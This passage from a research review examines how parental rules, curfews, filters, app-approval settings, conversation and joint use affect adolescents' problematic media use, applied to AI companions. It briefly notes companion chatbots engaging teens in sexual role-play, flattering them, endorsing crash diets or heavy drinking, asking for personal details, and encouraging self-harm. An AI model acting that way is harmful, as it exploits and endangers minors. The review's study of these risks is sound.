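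The average correlation for restriction, .01, hides this kind of variation and fits few populations well. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Way to Measure Media Violence* describes how to estimate instead the proportion of settings where an effect exceeds some threshold. If correlations across populations follow a bell curve, the table's figures imply that restriction goes with noticeably less problematic use (r below −.10) in about three populations out of ten, and with noticeably more (r above .10) in about as many.

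Age might explain some of the variation. In studies of adolescents over 14, Lukavská and colleagues found a correlation of .25 between restriction and more problematic use, and they advise caution about restricting older adolescents. But the 3,405 participants behind that figure come from only two papers, both on problematic gaming and both from Asia. Across all ages, restriction had a correlation of .16 with problematic gaming and −.08 with problematic internet use in general, neither clearly different from zero. The apparent effect of age could therefore be an effect of gaming, and the .25 is a poor guide to heavy chatbot use among older adolescents.

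### Parents who react and families that differ

Most studies in these reviews, including 29 of the 32 on social networks, are surveys taken at a single point in time. Such surveys can make a useful rule look harmful, because parents often set rules after they notice a problem.

Suppose that 100 adolescents are heading for problematic use and another 100 are not. Parents of 80 in the first group notice and set rules, as do parents of 20 in the second. The rules work for a quarter of the adolescents who needed them, so 20 of those 80 avoid the problem. A researcher who then surveys all 200 will find:

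| | Adolescents | With problematic use |
|---|---|---|
| Parents set rules | 100 | 60 |
| Parents set no rules | 100 | 20 |

The correlation between rules and problematic use is about +.41. The rules prevented 20 cases, yet they appear to triple the risk.

*Parental Monitoring of Early Adolescent Social Technology Use in the U.S* surveyed 248 parents and found that restriction was associated with more problematic internet use, while active mediation and deliberately choosing not to intervene were not. The restrictions may have made matters worse, or parents may have imposed them in response to existing problems.

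A Dutch study in Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues' review found that general rules about the internet were associated with fewer symptoms of social media addiction, while rules that parents imposed in reaction to their child's use were associated with more. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media*, surveyed Dutch adolescents three times at yearly intervals to work out whether the rules or the problematic use came first.

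Differences between families can make a useless strategy look protective. Parents who talk with their children about the internet, which researchers call active mediation, tend to be warm in other ways. In *Parenting Style and Child Internet Addiction in China*, which studied children with an average age of 10.6, active mediation had a correlation of .43 with a warm but firm style of parenting. Both had the same weak correlation with internet addiction, −.15. If the warmth protects children rather than the talking, a cold parent who learns to ask good questions about chatbots may achieve very little.

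*Active Parental Mediation and Adolescent Problematic Internet Use*, a study of 539 participants, reports a correlation of −.225 between active mediation and problematic use, much stronger than the pooled figure. When the researchers accounted for the quality of the relationship with the parents and how much the adolescents hid what they did online, the coefficient for active mediation shrank to −.015, practically zero.

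That drop has two possible explanations. Good relationships may lead parents to talk more and separately protect their children, in which case the talking itself does nothing. Or talking may improve the relationship and give adolescents less reason to hide things, in which case the talking works and the statistics show how. The researchers prefer the second explanation and estimate that nearly half of the link runs through the relationship. But talk and closeness would be correlated whichever causes the other, so one survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

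Families also differ in some ways that parents can't easily change. In *Parenting and Digital Media*, Coyne, Radesky and colleagues conclude from decades of research that a child's own characteristics and the parents' own media use also influence how children use media and how it affects them. An impulsive adolescent may get more rules and also run into more trouble. A parent who is always on the phone may set few rules and not follow them. Researchers who don't account for these differences will attribute their effects to mediation.

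Who answers the questions also matters. In every study that Lukavská and colleagues pooled, the children reported their own problematic use, and in most, they also described their parents. An adolescent who is miserable or has just had a row at home may give gloomy answers to both sets of questions, so mood alone can create a correlation between them. Asking the parents avoids this, but parents may describe the rules they meant to enforce rather than the ones they did.

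*Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children's Positive Digital Well-being*, a conference paper from April 2026, analysed 639 results from 88 studies. It found that the links between parenting and well-being varied with the source of the data and the children's sex and region but, surprisingly, not with their age.

That meta-analysis also covers good outcomes, which is unusual. None of the 32 studies of social networks measured whether mediation affected the benefits of using them, so a rule that kept adolescents away from both harmful posts and their friends would count as a complete success by their measures. This omission would matter even more in research on companions, because some adolescents say a chatbot is the only thing they can confide in.

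Finally, these correlations don't reflect how serious an outcome is. A pooled figure can combine studies that measured hours of television with studies that measured drug use. Rare events also barely affect a correlation. A parent who takes away a phone on the right night might prevent a suicide attempt, but the effect would not be detectable in a survey of 1,000 teenagers. Rules that cut everyone's screen time by half an hour could produce a sizeable correlation without preventing any emergencies.

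### Evidence from following children over time

Prospective studies measure what parents do and then, later, how their children are doing, so they give a better idea of which came first. Douglas Gentile and colleagues published one of the best known in 2014. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is screen time bad?* describes the participants as American children in third to fifth grade, roughly 8 to 11 years old, who were in an obesity prevention programme. The study's measure of "parental monitoring" combined limits on screen time with discussion of what the children watched, called restriction and active mediation in this report.

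Children whose parents did more of both later did better on outcomes including sleep, school performance, and social and aggressive behaviour. Gentile told Reuters Health that it was "a fairly small effect", but that the effects built up over time, according to Des Moines University's *Parents, monitor your kids’ media*. This build-up is the best argument against dismissing correlations such as −.06. A child who sleeps a little better every night may do a little better at school, and the benefits could add up over the years, which a single survey would miss.

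The order of events does not rule out every other explanation, though. Parents who limit television may also enforce bedtimes and check homework, and those habits would also come before the better sleep and grades. The measure combined rules with discussion, so the study can't show which helped. Parents of a nine-year-old in 2014 could control a television or family computer much more easily than parents of a 15-year-old can control a chatbot on a phone.

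### Meta's unpublished survey

Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends) is a more recent study with participants closer to the right age group. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with the University of Chicago to survey about 1,000 teenagers and their parents on social media habits. Details became public in February 2026 during testimony at a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, where Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, confirmed that Meta had not published the findings.

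The American Bazaar quotes the study as finding that "parental and household factors have little association" with how attentive teenagers said they were to their time on social media. Attentiveness here seems to mean how well teenagers notice and regulate their own use. Supervision was not associated with attentiveness, whether teenagers or parents described the supervision. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* adds that teenagers who had been through difficult events, such as bullying or family problems, reported less attentiveness.

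The survey can't show that parental controls don't work, although that headline and much of the coverage treat the lack of association as proof. If worried parents supervise more, and their supervision helps a little, the two tendencies can cancel out and leave no association. Meta's lawyers also argued that the study measured only whether teenagers felt they were using social media too much, not whether they were addicted. That point has some merit, though the lawyers had an obvious interest in making it. A measure of attentiveness also leaves out harms such as sexual messages from strangers, which supervision might reduce even if a teenager spends just as long online.

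The survey was also rather small for detecting a weak correlation. If the true correlation were .06, as strong as the one Collier and colleagues found for restriction, a survey of 1,000 families would miss it about half the time. Project MYST is good evidence that ordinary supervision doesn't make a large difference to how well teenagers regulate their social media use, but it could easily have missed a difference as small as those in the meta-analyses.

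## Rules, time limits and blocking

Restriction is easier for parents than the other kinds of mediation. A parent who takes the phone away at night doesn't need to understand chatbots or have a difficult conversation. Restriction is meant to reduce harm by reducing time with an AI companion. Pooled surveys find almost no link between restriction and fewer problems, but they mix rules that worked with rules that parents set because something had already gone wrong. Experiments, and studies that follow the same families for years, better show what restriction can do.

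### Evasion, substitution and backlash

Rules fail through evasion when the adolescent keeps using the same companion another way, such as on a school laptop, or at another time of day. They fail through substitution when the adolescent switches to something just as harmful, such as a different chatbot. They fail through backlash when the rule makes the companion more attractive or turns the adolescent against the parent.

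The effect of a rule on harmful use depends on how much use it blocks and how much of that comes back:

fall in harmful use = share of use blocked × (1 − share of blocked use that returns in another form)

Suppose 40% of an adolescent's conversations with a companion happen after 9pm, and a parent switches off the phone at that time. If half of those conversations move to the afternoon or to a laptop, harmful use falls by 20% (0.4 × 0.5). If the adolescent reacts against the rule by adding more conversations than it blocked, harmful use rises.

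### Trials with younger children

The best evidence that restriction can reduce use comes from children much younger than 13. Robinson's *Reducing Children's Television Viewing to Prevent Obesity* (1999) reports on 192 children, with an average age of 8.9, at two primary schools in San Jose, California. Teachers at one school gave 18 lessons on cutting down television, videos and video games. Their pupils tried to go ten days without any of these and then to keep to seven hours a week. Each pupil's family also received a device that locked onto the television's plug and limited each person's viewing time.

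Television viewing at the school with the lessons fell by about a third compared with the other school, according to both children and parents. Body mass index (weight relative to height) rose at both schools as the children got older, but it rose less at the school with the lessons (from 18.4 to 18.7) than at the other school (from 18.1 to 18.8). Trained staff measured height and weight, so the body mass index result doesn't depend on families reporting honestly.

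But only 42% of parents reported installing the lock, and the lessons were designed to make children want to watch less, so Robinson's trial tested persuasion as much as restriction. It also had only one school in each group, so another difference between the schools could explain the results. Raters at PEDro, a database of clinical trials, scored it 6 out of 10 and did not count its allocation as random.

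Robinson also worked on a trial that relied more on the lock. Epstein, Roemmich and colleagues studied 70 children aged 4 to 7 in *A randomized trial of the effects of reducing television viewing* (2008). *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* reports that the device blocked about half of the television and computer time in one group of homes and recorded use electronically. Viewing in that group fell by almost 18 hours a week, about five times the fall in the comparison group. Epstein and colleagues concluded that the benefit for body weight probably came from children eating less rather than moving more.

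Restrictions can greatly reduce use when parents control the only means of access. A six-year-old who has run out of television time can't keep watching on a school laptop, but an adolescent blocked from a chatbot can often continue elsewhere. Snacking in front of the television also depends directly on hours of viewing, while dependence on a companion may not fall in proportion to hours of use.

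Adolescents may also be harder to influence. The review *Media Awareness and Screen Time Reduction in Children, Youth or Families* includes a randomised trial of a four-month school programme for 1,085 students aged 11 to 17, which did not reduce their screen time. But the programme used teacher training, posters and opportunities for exercise rather than device locks, so the trial didn't test whether locks work at that age.

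### Filters at home

Many families use filters that block pornography and other unsuitable websites. Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), first analysed a European survey from 2010 with 13,176 pairs of parents and 11- to 16-year-olds. In homes without a filter, 23.2% of the young people had seen sexual material online in the past year, compared with 16.5% in homes with one. From this gap they worked out how many homes would need a filter to protect one more young person:

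1 ÷ (0.232 − 0.165) ≈ 15 homes

The number varied by type of material, from 17 homes for nudity to 77 for violent pornography. Przybylski and Nash had decided that a worthwhile filter should need fewer than ten.

Age differences may explain part of even this small benefit. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), and 11-year-olds had seen far less sexual material (8% against 35%). If the age groups were equal in size and filters had no effect, these differences would still produce a gap of about three percentage points, nearly half of the gap in the survey. The true figure could then be closer to 27 homes than 15.

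Przybylski and Nash then surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and their parents, after publishing their predictions. About 39% of the adolescents had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their home had a filter. Those in homes with filters were more likely to have seen violent pornography (14% compared with 7%). The filters are unlikely to have caused this difference, and some parents may have turned one on after discovering what their child was watching. That could also hide a modest benefit from filters, which is one reason Przybylski and Nash call for randomised trials.

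Home filters will probably do even less to prevent sexual conversations with AI companions. They mostly block whole websites, so they can't block sexual role-play on ChatGPT without also blocking homework help.

### Rules set in advance and restrictions in the moment

Parents can set a rule in advance, such as keeping phones downstairs at night, or react in the moment, such as by telling a teenager who is typing at midnight to turn the phone off. Geurts and colleagues measured both in their 2024 study of 1,928 Dutch adolescents, who were 13 on average when the yearly surveys began in 2016. They compared each family with its own usual level, so a permanently strict parent or an impulsive child can't explain the results, as they could in most of the surveys in the meta-analyses.

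When adolescents had more symptoms of problematic social media use than usual, their parents set fewer rules a year later (standardised coefficient of −0.25) and restricted use in the moment more often (0.25). The researchers treat 0.12 as a large effect in this kind of study. Neither kind of restriction predicted a change in symptoms a year later.

That result doesn't prove that rules are useless. The first coefficient for the effect of rules on later symptoms was 0.067, with a standard error of 0.062, which gives a 95% confidence interval of:

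0.067 ± 1.96 × 0.062 = −0.05 to 0.19

A negative number here would mean that rules protect, so the data are compatible with a small protective effect but not a large one. Surveys a year apart would also miss benefits that faded within months. Only 712 of the adolescents remained in the third survey. Most of the others left because whole classes or schools dropped out, but those who left had more symptoms to begin with, so the study lost some of the adolescents most relevant to the question.

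Geurts and colleagues suggest that parents give up on clear rules when these don't seem to work, and then interrupt more often. This may be more important for companions than the finding about rules. If parents respond to companions in the same way, rules will be weakest in the families with the worst problems. Another possible explanation is that adolescents who can't stop using social media notice interruptions more.

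Rules might be better at preventing a problem than at ending one. Geurts, Koning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use*. They followed 315 young people in the Netherlands who had at most one symptom of problematic social media use at the start. The parental rules they studied covered how long, when and where the young people could use the internet. Over about 18 months, a third of those who stayed in the study developed at least two symptoms.

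Strict rules made no difference overall, but their apparent effect changed with age. Each standard deviation of extra strictness was associated with 43% lower odds of developing problems at about 12.3 years and 81% higher odds at about 15.7. The reduction was larger for younger children, and the increase was larger for older ones. Rules had no significant effect between those ages, a range that includes most 13- to 15-year-olds, so they seemed to protect only children younger than the adolescents discussed here.

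The result for older adolescents is the less reliable of the two. If ages in the sample followed a bell curve, only about 50 of the 315 participants were over 15.7, and older participants were more likely to drop out. Parents also relaxed their rules a lot as their children grew up, so a 16-year-old with strict rules was unusual. Those parents may have already noticed something that the questionnaire did not capture.

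Geurts and colleagues explain the possible harm to older adolescents by reactance, the urge to take back a threatened freedom, often by doing the forbidden thing. They cite a study in which university students with more restrictive parents recalled liking the forbidden content more during their school years and watching it more often with friends. Amy Nathanson reported much the same about adolescents and television in 2002, and also found that those with more restrictive parents had less positive attitudes towards their parents. But neither study shows that bans backfire, because parents have more reason to ban violent films if their child already loves them.

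In the study of onset, rules were no more protective when parents involved their children in setting them, as many parenting guides advise, or when parents were warmer in general. The sample was too small to detect small effects, so the advice may still be right, but a large benefit is unlikely.

### The British pilot of 2026

The UK government commissioned the research company Savanta to find out how families cope with limits on social media. For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), Savanta interviewed parents and 13- to 17-year-olds in 309 households before and after a trial that ran from 2 to 31 May. In 78 of the households, parents made no changes. In the others, parents limited Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit to 15 minutes a day each, blocked them from 9pm to 7am, or removed them altogether.

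| Restriction | Kept to it fully | Kept to it with small changes | Did not keep to it | Main benefit reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day per app | 32 of 75 (43%) | 28 (37%) | 15 (20%) | More deliberate use |
| Curfew, 9pm to 7am | 53 of 81 (65%) | 23 (28%) | 5 (6%) | Better sleep |
| App removal | 51 of 73 (70%) | 19 (26%) | 3 (4%) | Better focus and more family time |

The 15-minute limit was the hardest to keep because it cut adolescents off in the middle of conversations, and parents had to deal with repeated requests for more time all day. Parents who gave in sometimes forgot to turn the limit back on. Some families also set it up wrongly, allowing 15 minutes for all the apps together.

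Once parents had set up the curfew, it needed far less attention because the phone enforced it. Adolescents said they fell asleep faster and felt less tired the next day. Many families kept some version of it after the trial. But many already had a similar bedtime rule, and they often noticed little change.

Removing the apps reduced social media use the most and caused the most distress. One parent said of their son, "For the first week he was horrendous." Many adolescents then grew calmer, and some were relieved to be free of social media. Others felt cut off from friends for the whole month, especially without Snapchat, where many made plans and some kept all their contacts.

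#### Workarounds

Adolescents in all three groups got round the restrictions by using tablets, laptops, old phones, web browsers and other people's phones. Some parents responded by confiscating spare devices, changing passcodes or moving laptops into shared rooms, which made enforcement much more work. Adolescents under the curfew often used social media more just before 9pm and checked it again first thing in the morning.

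Much of the time saved went to other screens, such as YouTube, television and games. One parent had expected their daughter to spend less time on her phone, but her use "just transferred to other places". Some adolescents did read, draw, exercise or see friends more, which was easier for those who already had a sport or club.

Families had a good reason to relax the rules for schoolwork. The trial took place during exam season, and some adolescents revised with TikTok videos or discussed homework on Snapchat. One family allowed TikTok again after two weeks for this reason. Some parents also accidentally blocked homework tools, alarms or the entire phone.

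#### How much the pilot can show

The study was not designed to show what the restrictions caused. Families reported the benefits in interviews, and nobody checked how much the adolescents actually used their phones. Exams, a school holiday and good weather could also have changed how they slept and spent their time.

Savanta gives two accounts of how families ended up in their groups, neither of which describes random allocation. In one, recruiters explained all the options and families joined the group they felt most comfortable with. In the other, families did not know in advance which restriction they would get, and some switched because they felt unable to keep to theirs. Some families left the app-removal group because they didn't think they could enforce a ban, so that group's 70% figure partly reflects how determined the remaining families were.

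Parents acting alone would probably find these restrictions harder to enforce than parents in the trial did. Families could earn £100 for taking part, including a £20 bonus that they lost if they abandoned the trial completely. Parents could also blame the rule on the researchers, and adolescents knew it would end within a month. But most of the adolescents' friends had no such limits, which made the restrictions more isolating than a rule for everyone might be, and this is one argument for bans set by law.

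### What a night curfew would reach

The pilot did not cover AI companions, so an adolescent whose social media stopped at 9pm could still have talked to a chatbot until morning. A curfew that blocks a list of apps works only if the list is complete. Charging every device in the kitchen overnight is more reliable, though an adolescent who uses a phone as an alarm may need a separate clock.

Such a curfew would probably improve sleep, but its effect on other harms depends on when they happen. A chatbot can engage in sexual role-play or approve of a crash diet at four in the afternoon. An adolescent who depends on a companion can hurry to tell it the day's troubles before nine, much as adolescents in the pilot hurried to finish their conversations with friends.

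A night-time curfew could help or harm an adolescent in crisis. They may be alone with suicidal thoughts while everyone else is asleep, and the curfew keeps them away from a chatbot that might make things worse, but it also takes away whatever they use to cope. In the pilot, a 17-year-old with mental health problems called the phone "a means of escape" and said their mind was more active at night. Parents who impose a curfew on an adolescent like this should make sure the adolescent can still wake someone or call a helpline.

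### When the companion also helps with homework

A complete block on a general assistant stops adolescents from using it for homework, while a curfew still leaves them most of the evening to do so. If families in the pilot gave in over TikTok revision videos, they would probably give in sooner over a chatbot that can explain every subject.

Parents can allow a chatbot "for homework only", but they can't tell whether an adolescent is keeping to that rule without looking at the conversations. A rule about where they can use it may work better. An adolescent who can use ChatGPT only on a laptop in the living room can still get help with chemistry, but probably won't start a romance with it while family members are in the room. This rule is partly a form of monitoring, and it fails as soon as the adolescent has a private phone with a browser. Controls inside the chatbot could in principle allow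 homework help and block romance, which no setting on the phone can do well.

### Browsers, other apps and approving downloads

Deleting a companion app often leaves its website available, and the adolescent may be able to sign in there and continue the same conversation. Parents can block the website too, but there are many other companion sites. Snapchat and WhatsApp have built-in chatbots, so a parent who lets an adolescent use them to message friends may be allowing a chatbot as well.

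How well blocking works depends on what the adolescent wants from a companion. Blocking every route to a service could work for an adolescent who is attached to a particular character on it. Blocking one service achieves much less if the adolescent is lonely and just wants someone to talk to, because they can switch to almost any other chatbot.

Apple and Google both let parents approve each new app before a child can install it. In the pilot, parents used these settings to stop adolescents from reinstalling removed apps. This was the hardest restriction to get around on the phone itself. Parents only have to make a decision when the adolescent asks for an app, so they don't have to argue about it every day.

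For dedicated companion apps, requiring a parent's approval to install them is probably more effective than a time limit. A request to install one can alert a parent who knew nothing about companions. Refusing the request can prevent a relationship from starting, which fits the evidence that rules are more useful for preventing problems in younger children than for ending them in older ones. It makes sense to turn approval on when a child gets their first phone.

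Requiring parental approval for new apps is a good way to keep out Character.AI or Replika, but it does little about general assistants, which an adolescent can open in a browser without installing anything. Approval on a phone also has no effect on a school laptop. Most adolescents who turn to a chatbot for support can find one without using either app.

### Losing a companion suddenly

An effective ban can also cause distress. In the pilot, friendships mostly survived the loss of an app because adolescents could text, phone or meet their friends. A companion usually exists only on its own service, so blocking that service ends the relationship. But adolescents who lose a companion are spared the feeling of missing out that upset many who lost Snapchat, because nobody else is continuing the conversation without them.

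The clearest evidence of grief after losing a companion comes mainly from adults. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users wrote online that they felt they had lost a partner. Their companions had changed overnight without their consent, a little like what happens when a parent deletes an adolescent's app. But many of these adults had paid for a romantic partner, and users who were not troubled by the change had little reason to post. The posts are therefore evidence that some users grieved, but not of how common grief was.

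The evidence on adolescents comes mostly from the small group of Character.AI users described earlier, who were upset by updates or went back after quitting. None of this shows how often a parent's ban causes serious distress, or how long the distress lasts. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s cut off many adolescents at about the same time, and a study of them could come much closer to an answer.

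Adolescents who lost all their apps in the pilot often said they would have preferred to cut down gradually. That seems sensible for an adolescent who is dependent on a companion but in no immediate danger, because it leaves time to find other people to confide in. But it also leaves more time to find a way round the rule, and nobody seems to have tested gradual reduction with AI companions. If a companion is encouraging suicide or self-harm, parents should stop the conversations at once and make sure the adolescent has a person to talk to that same day.

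## Talking about companions and using them together

Active mediation has an advantage over rules, because an adolescent who has learned to distrust a chatbot's flattery can still distrust it on a school laptop, where home rules don't apply. But a parent has to persuade the teenager, often about a relationship the parent has never seen. Experiments show that an adult's comments can change how children respond to television, but most of those children were under 13, and their opinions changed more readily than their behaviour.

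### How talk is meant to work

Parents can comment on facts ("that's fake blood") or on values ("he shouldn't have hit him"). With a companion, a parent might point out that the software can write "I missed you" to anyone, or that a boyfriend who sulked whenever you logged off would be treating you badly.

Either comment gives the child a second opinion. Piotrowski (2017) describes the theory behind this in *The parental media mediation context of young children's media use*. A media message should influence a child more when it agrees with the views of the people around them, and usually less when it conflicts with those views.

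Restriction is supposed to reduce exposure, whereas talk is supposed to reduce the harm done by each hour of exposure. Researchers can test this with an equation such as:

aggression = a + b × exposure + c × talk + d × (exposure × talk)

Here aggression rises by b + d × talk with each extra hour of violent television. If talk works as the theory describes, d is negative, and the same hour does less harm in families that talk more. The c term covers any effect of talk that doesn't depend on what the child watches. The weak pooled correlations between talk and aggression can't separate c from d, because children whose parents talk to them a lot may be calmer whether or not they watch violent television.

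### Experiments on television and advertising

Nathanson and Cantor (2000), in *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement*, report an experiment with 351 second to sixth graders, roughly 7 to 12 years old. The researchers encouraged some of them to think about the victim's feelings before they watched a violent cartoon. Boys who watched it without that encouragement became more inclined to aggression than a comparison group, but boys who received it did not. The cartoon had no effect on girls, even without the encouragement.

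*A matter of style* (Fikkers, Piotrowski and Valkenburg, 2017) describes other experiments with more mixed results. In one from 1973, an adult's comments reduced aggression in 10-year-olds but not in 5-year-olds. In one from 1985, mothers' comments worked only on boys. Nathanson tested comments again in 2004 and found no reduction in aggressive behaviour, although they did affect what children knew and thought about television violence.

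Researchers who test for an effect in several subgroups are also more likely to find one by chance. With four independent subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

In a 1968 experiment, an adult's comments reduced children's aggression only if that adult was still in the room when the researchers observed them. The children may have behaved well only because someone who disapproved was present. This result is probably the most worrying one for parents of companion users, because adolescents mostly talk to companions alone.

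In most of these experiments a researcher made the comments, but *Parental Evaluative Mediation Used to Lessen Behavior* (1995), a master's thesis, used the children's own parents. Preschoolers watched violent film scenes alone, with a parent who discussed the scenes, or with a parent who did not, and then played together for ten minutes on camera. Aggression did not differ significantly among the three groups. But preschoolers may be too young for this kind of discussion to help, as an experiment on advertising suggests.

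That experiment, in *Reducing Children's Susceptibility to Commercials* (2007), involved 206 children aged 5 to 10. Factual comments made them more knowledgeable and sceptical about advertising, and evaluative comments made them like the commercials less. Both kinds of comment reduced the commercials' influence on children older than 6, but younger children had trouble taking in either.

Fikkers and colleagues suggest that talk does less for aggression than for attitudes to an advertisement because hitting another child is much further from what the adult was talking about. They cite a meta-analysis in which media literacy lessons, which teach people to analyse media critically, had larger effects on knowledge and beliefs about media than on behaviour. A parent might similarly convince a teenager that a companion's praise is automatic without changing how often the teenager seeks it.

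Talking can also draw attention to the wrong thing. Mendoza (2007), in *Mapping Parental Mediation and Making Connections with Media Literacy*, describes research in which college students and their parents looked back on the students' high school years. Students tended to have a worse body image if their parents had talked about incidental features of programmes, such as the actors' thin bodies, and a better one if their parents had discussed the plot and characters. Parents may have brought up thinness because their child was already worried about weight, so this doesn't prove that the comments did damage. It is still a reason not to bring up a teenager's AI romance constantly.

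### Supportive and controlling talk

Adolescents can react in opposite ways to the same point about a companion, depending on how a parent makes it. Autonomy-supportive parents give their reasons and take the adolescent's view seriously, while controlling parents press the adolescent to agree, for example with guilt, anger or threats.

In *Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale*, Valkenburg, Piotrowski and colleagues (2013) built a questionnaire to tell these styles apart and tested it on 761 young people aged 10 to 14. In one question, they imagine their parents telling them that fighting in the media is different from fighting in real life. They then rate how much they agree that their parents "would be curious how I feel about this", and that their parents would care only about their own opinion.

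The same parent may use both styles, sometimes asking good questions and sometimes lecturing. When Fikkers and colleagues used the questionnaire, supportive and controlling talk had a correlation of +.13, so parents who did more of one tended to do very slightly more of the other.

Style should matter more as children get older, because adolescents increasingly see their media use as their own business. Meeus, Beyens and colleagues (2018) explain in *Managing Positive and Negative Media Effects Among Adolescents* that a parent who interferes without giving reasons may seem to have no right to do so. That can set off reactance, as a rule might. A companion is presumably more personal than a television programme, since the conversations may be about a crush, a friend or the parents.

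The evidence that a supportive style makes talk protective is weak, though the theory is convincing. Fikkers and colleagues surveyed 1,029 Dutch 10- to 14-year-olds in 2012 and most of them again a year later. Those whose parents talked in a supportive way were slightly less aggressive (r = −.13), and those whose parents talked in a controlling way were slightly more aggressive (r = .12). But neither style clearly changed the link between violent media and aggression. The standardised estimate of this change (d) was 0.05 for supportive talk and 0.02 for controlling talk, where a negative number would have meant protection.

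Meeus and colleagues surveyed 475 Flemish adolescents with an average age of 14.6, which is closer to the age of most companion users. Supportive talk did not weaken the link between antisocial media and antisocial behaviour, but it did strengthen the link between media showing kind or helpful people and the adolescents' own helpful behaviour. If this also holds for companions, parents may do more good by building on a useful conversation than by criticising a bad one. For example, they could encourage a teenager who has rehearsed an apology with a chatbot to go and make it.

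In both surveys, adolescents whose parents explained restrictions and listened to objections saw less violent or antisocial content. Among the Dutch adolescents, those whose parents enforced rules inconsistently saw more. Parents can both talk and set rules, and explaining a rule seems better than imposing it without a reason or enforcing it inconsistently. But these links were measured at a single point in time, and in the Dutch study, no style of restriction predicted a change in exposure to violence over the following year.

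### Watching and playing together

When parents follow the common advice to watch television with their children, staying silent during something objectionable may seem like approval. Education Week (2004) quotes a description of this silence as "an implicit endorsement".

Mendoza reports that adolescents whose parents watched sexual, violent or drug-related programmes with them tended to develop similar viewing habits. But parents who like violent television are more likely to watch it with their children, so the similarity may come from shared taste rather than from watching together. Shared taste may also explain the pooled link between coviewing and slightly worse outcomes.

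Young children can also learn slightly more from digital media when they use it with an adult. *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning* (Taylor, Sala and colleagues, 2024) pooled 17 studies of children aged 6 and under and found a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is good when the child is using a counting app, but an adult's company might also make a child more likely to learn a bad lesson, unless the adult objects to it.

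The most encouraging evidence for adolescents comes from research on video games. *Game On… Girls* (Coyne, Padilla-Walker and colleagues, 2011) found that girls who played with their parents were less aggressive, had fewer problems such as anxiety or low mood, and were more helpful to others. They also felt slightly closer to their parents, though that link was marginal. The study found none of these links for boys. It covered 287 families, and the girls were 11 to 16, according to Time's *Why Parents Should Play Video Games With Their Daughters*.

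Girls who already get on with their parents are probably more willing to play video games with them. The benefit might also come from spending time together, whatever the activity, as Padilla-Walker suggested in Welsh's *Girls Who Play Video Games With Dad Are Happier*. If so, a parent who dislikes chatbots could go for a walk with their daughter instead.

Using a companion together can show a parent what the software does, but not necessarily what the adolescent uses it for. Mario Kart is still the same activity when a parent joins in, but a conversation with a companion is no longer private. A teenager who tells a chatbot about self-harm at night will probably ask it about something harmless when their mother is sitting beside them.

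### Eleven families on Character.AI

In *Exploring AI Companions Together*, Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026) had parents and teenagers in the United States use AI companions together between August 2025 and January 2026. Sixteen families started, but five dropped out for lack of time, leaving 11 pairs, each a mother and a child aged 13 to 15. Four of the mothers had never heard of AI companions, and only one of the teenagers had used one before.

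The study took four weeks and gradually gave the teenagers more independence:

- **Introduction:** the researchers explained Character.AI, its risks and what to do if a conversation felt unsafe.
- **Week 1:** parent and teenager talked to at least three characters together, for about ten minutes each. The researchers supplied the categories and some example prompts.
- **Week 2:** each pair chose two more characters. They also wrote stories about a teenager trying the app for the first time and sorted what they had seen into good signs, warning signs and reasons to stop.
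- **Week 3:** the teenagers used the app alone and built a character of their own, with a check-in of about five minutes on days they used it. They decided how much to tell their parents.

The researchers then interviewed each pair together and, briefly, apart.

#### What the families learned about the software

Much of the time the families just had fun. They talked to a mushroom character, teased rude characters and laughed at the replies. One mother said that she and her children probably wouldn't have talked for so long without the study.

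They also noticed how the characters worked. One pair saw descriptions of shyness, blushing and fidgeting appear repeatedly. Another pair, fans of the singer Brandi Carlile, noticed that the character based on her made up a stepson. One teenager found that a pirate's talk of rum triggered content warnings, but a threat of violence from an "ex-best friend" did not.

Building a character seems to have been especially useful. The teenagers found that a few lines of description were enough to produce an apparent personality, which changed how some families saw the characters they had met earlier. One boy told his character to reply only "zzz", but it kept talking.

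#### What the mothers learned about their children

Some mothers were reassured. When a character asked one girl for her Instagram name, she made one up on the spot. Others were surprised by what their children missed. A boy was slow to notice that a conversation was turning sexual, and a girl took a character's encouragement to drink heavily as a joke until her mother pointed it out. A parent reading a log could also have spotted these messages, but couldn't have seen how long the teenager took to notice the problem.

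But the mothers didn't see everything. One girl ignored the rules she had agreed on with her mother because she enjoyed playing with rude characters. A boy admitted that he behaved differently without his mother there: "When I was on my own, I felt like I could insult them." A teenager who hides something as harmless as insulting a chatbot might also hide a romance with one.

By the end, several teenagers said they preferred using the characters with family or friends. Gupta and colleagues suggest that companies should build companions for shared use, and that isolation may come more from how current apps are designed than from anything inherent in companions. That may be true for teenagers who want entertainment, but privacy is a large part of the attraction for those who want someone to confide in.

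#### What the study can't show

Gupta and colleagues did not measure dependence, distress or any other harm, and had no comparison group. Their results show that some families can do this and enjoy it, not that it protects anyone. Even if they had checked all 11 teenagers for harm and found none, the true rate could have been quite high. The highest rate still compatible with no cases in 11, at the usual 5% level, comes from:

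(1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.24

In other words, a study this small could easily miss a harm that affected one teenager in five.

The families were also unlikely to be the ones in the most trouble. Ten of the 11 mothers had a degree, every household earned at least $75,000 a year, and most pairs described a trusting relationship. One mother said that exploring companions together could be risky for families without open communication. Only one teenager had used a companion before, so the study provides very little evidence on how to help a teenager who is already attached to one.

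The study also introduced ten teenagers to a product they had not used. The researchers debated whether that was ethical, and went ahead partly because many teenagers already come across companions without any adult support. Nobody knows whether joint exploration makes later use safer or just more likely. I expect the balance of benefit and risk to be better for a teenager who is about to try a companion anyway than for one with no interest.

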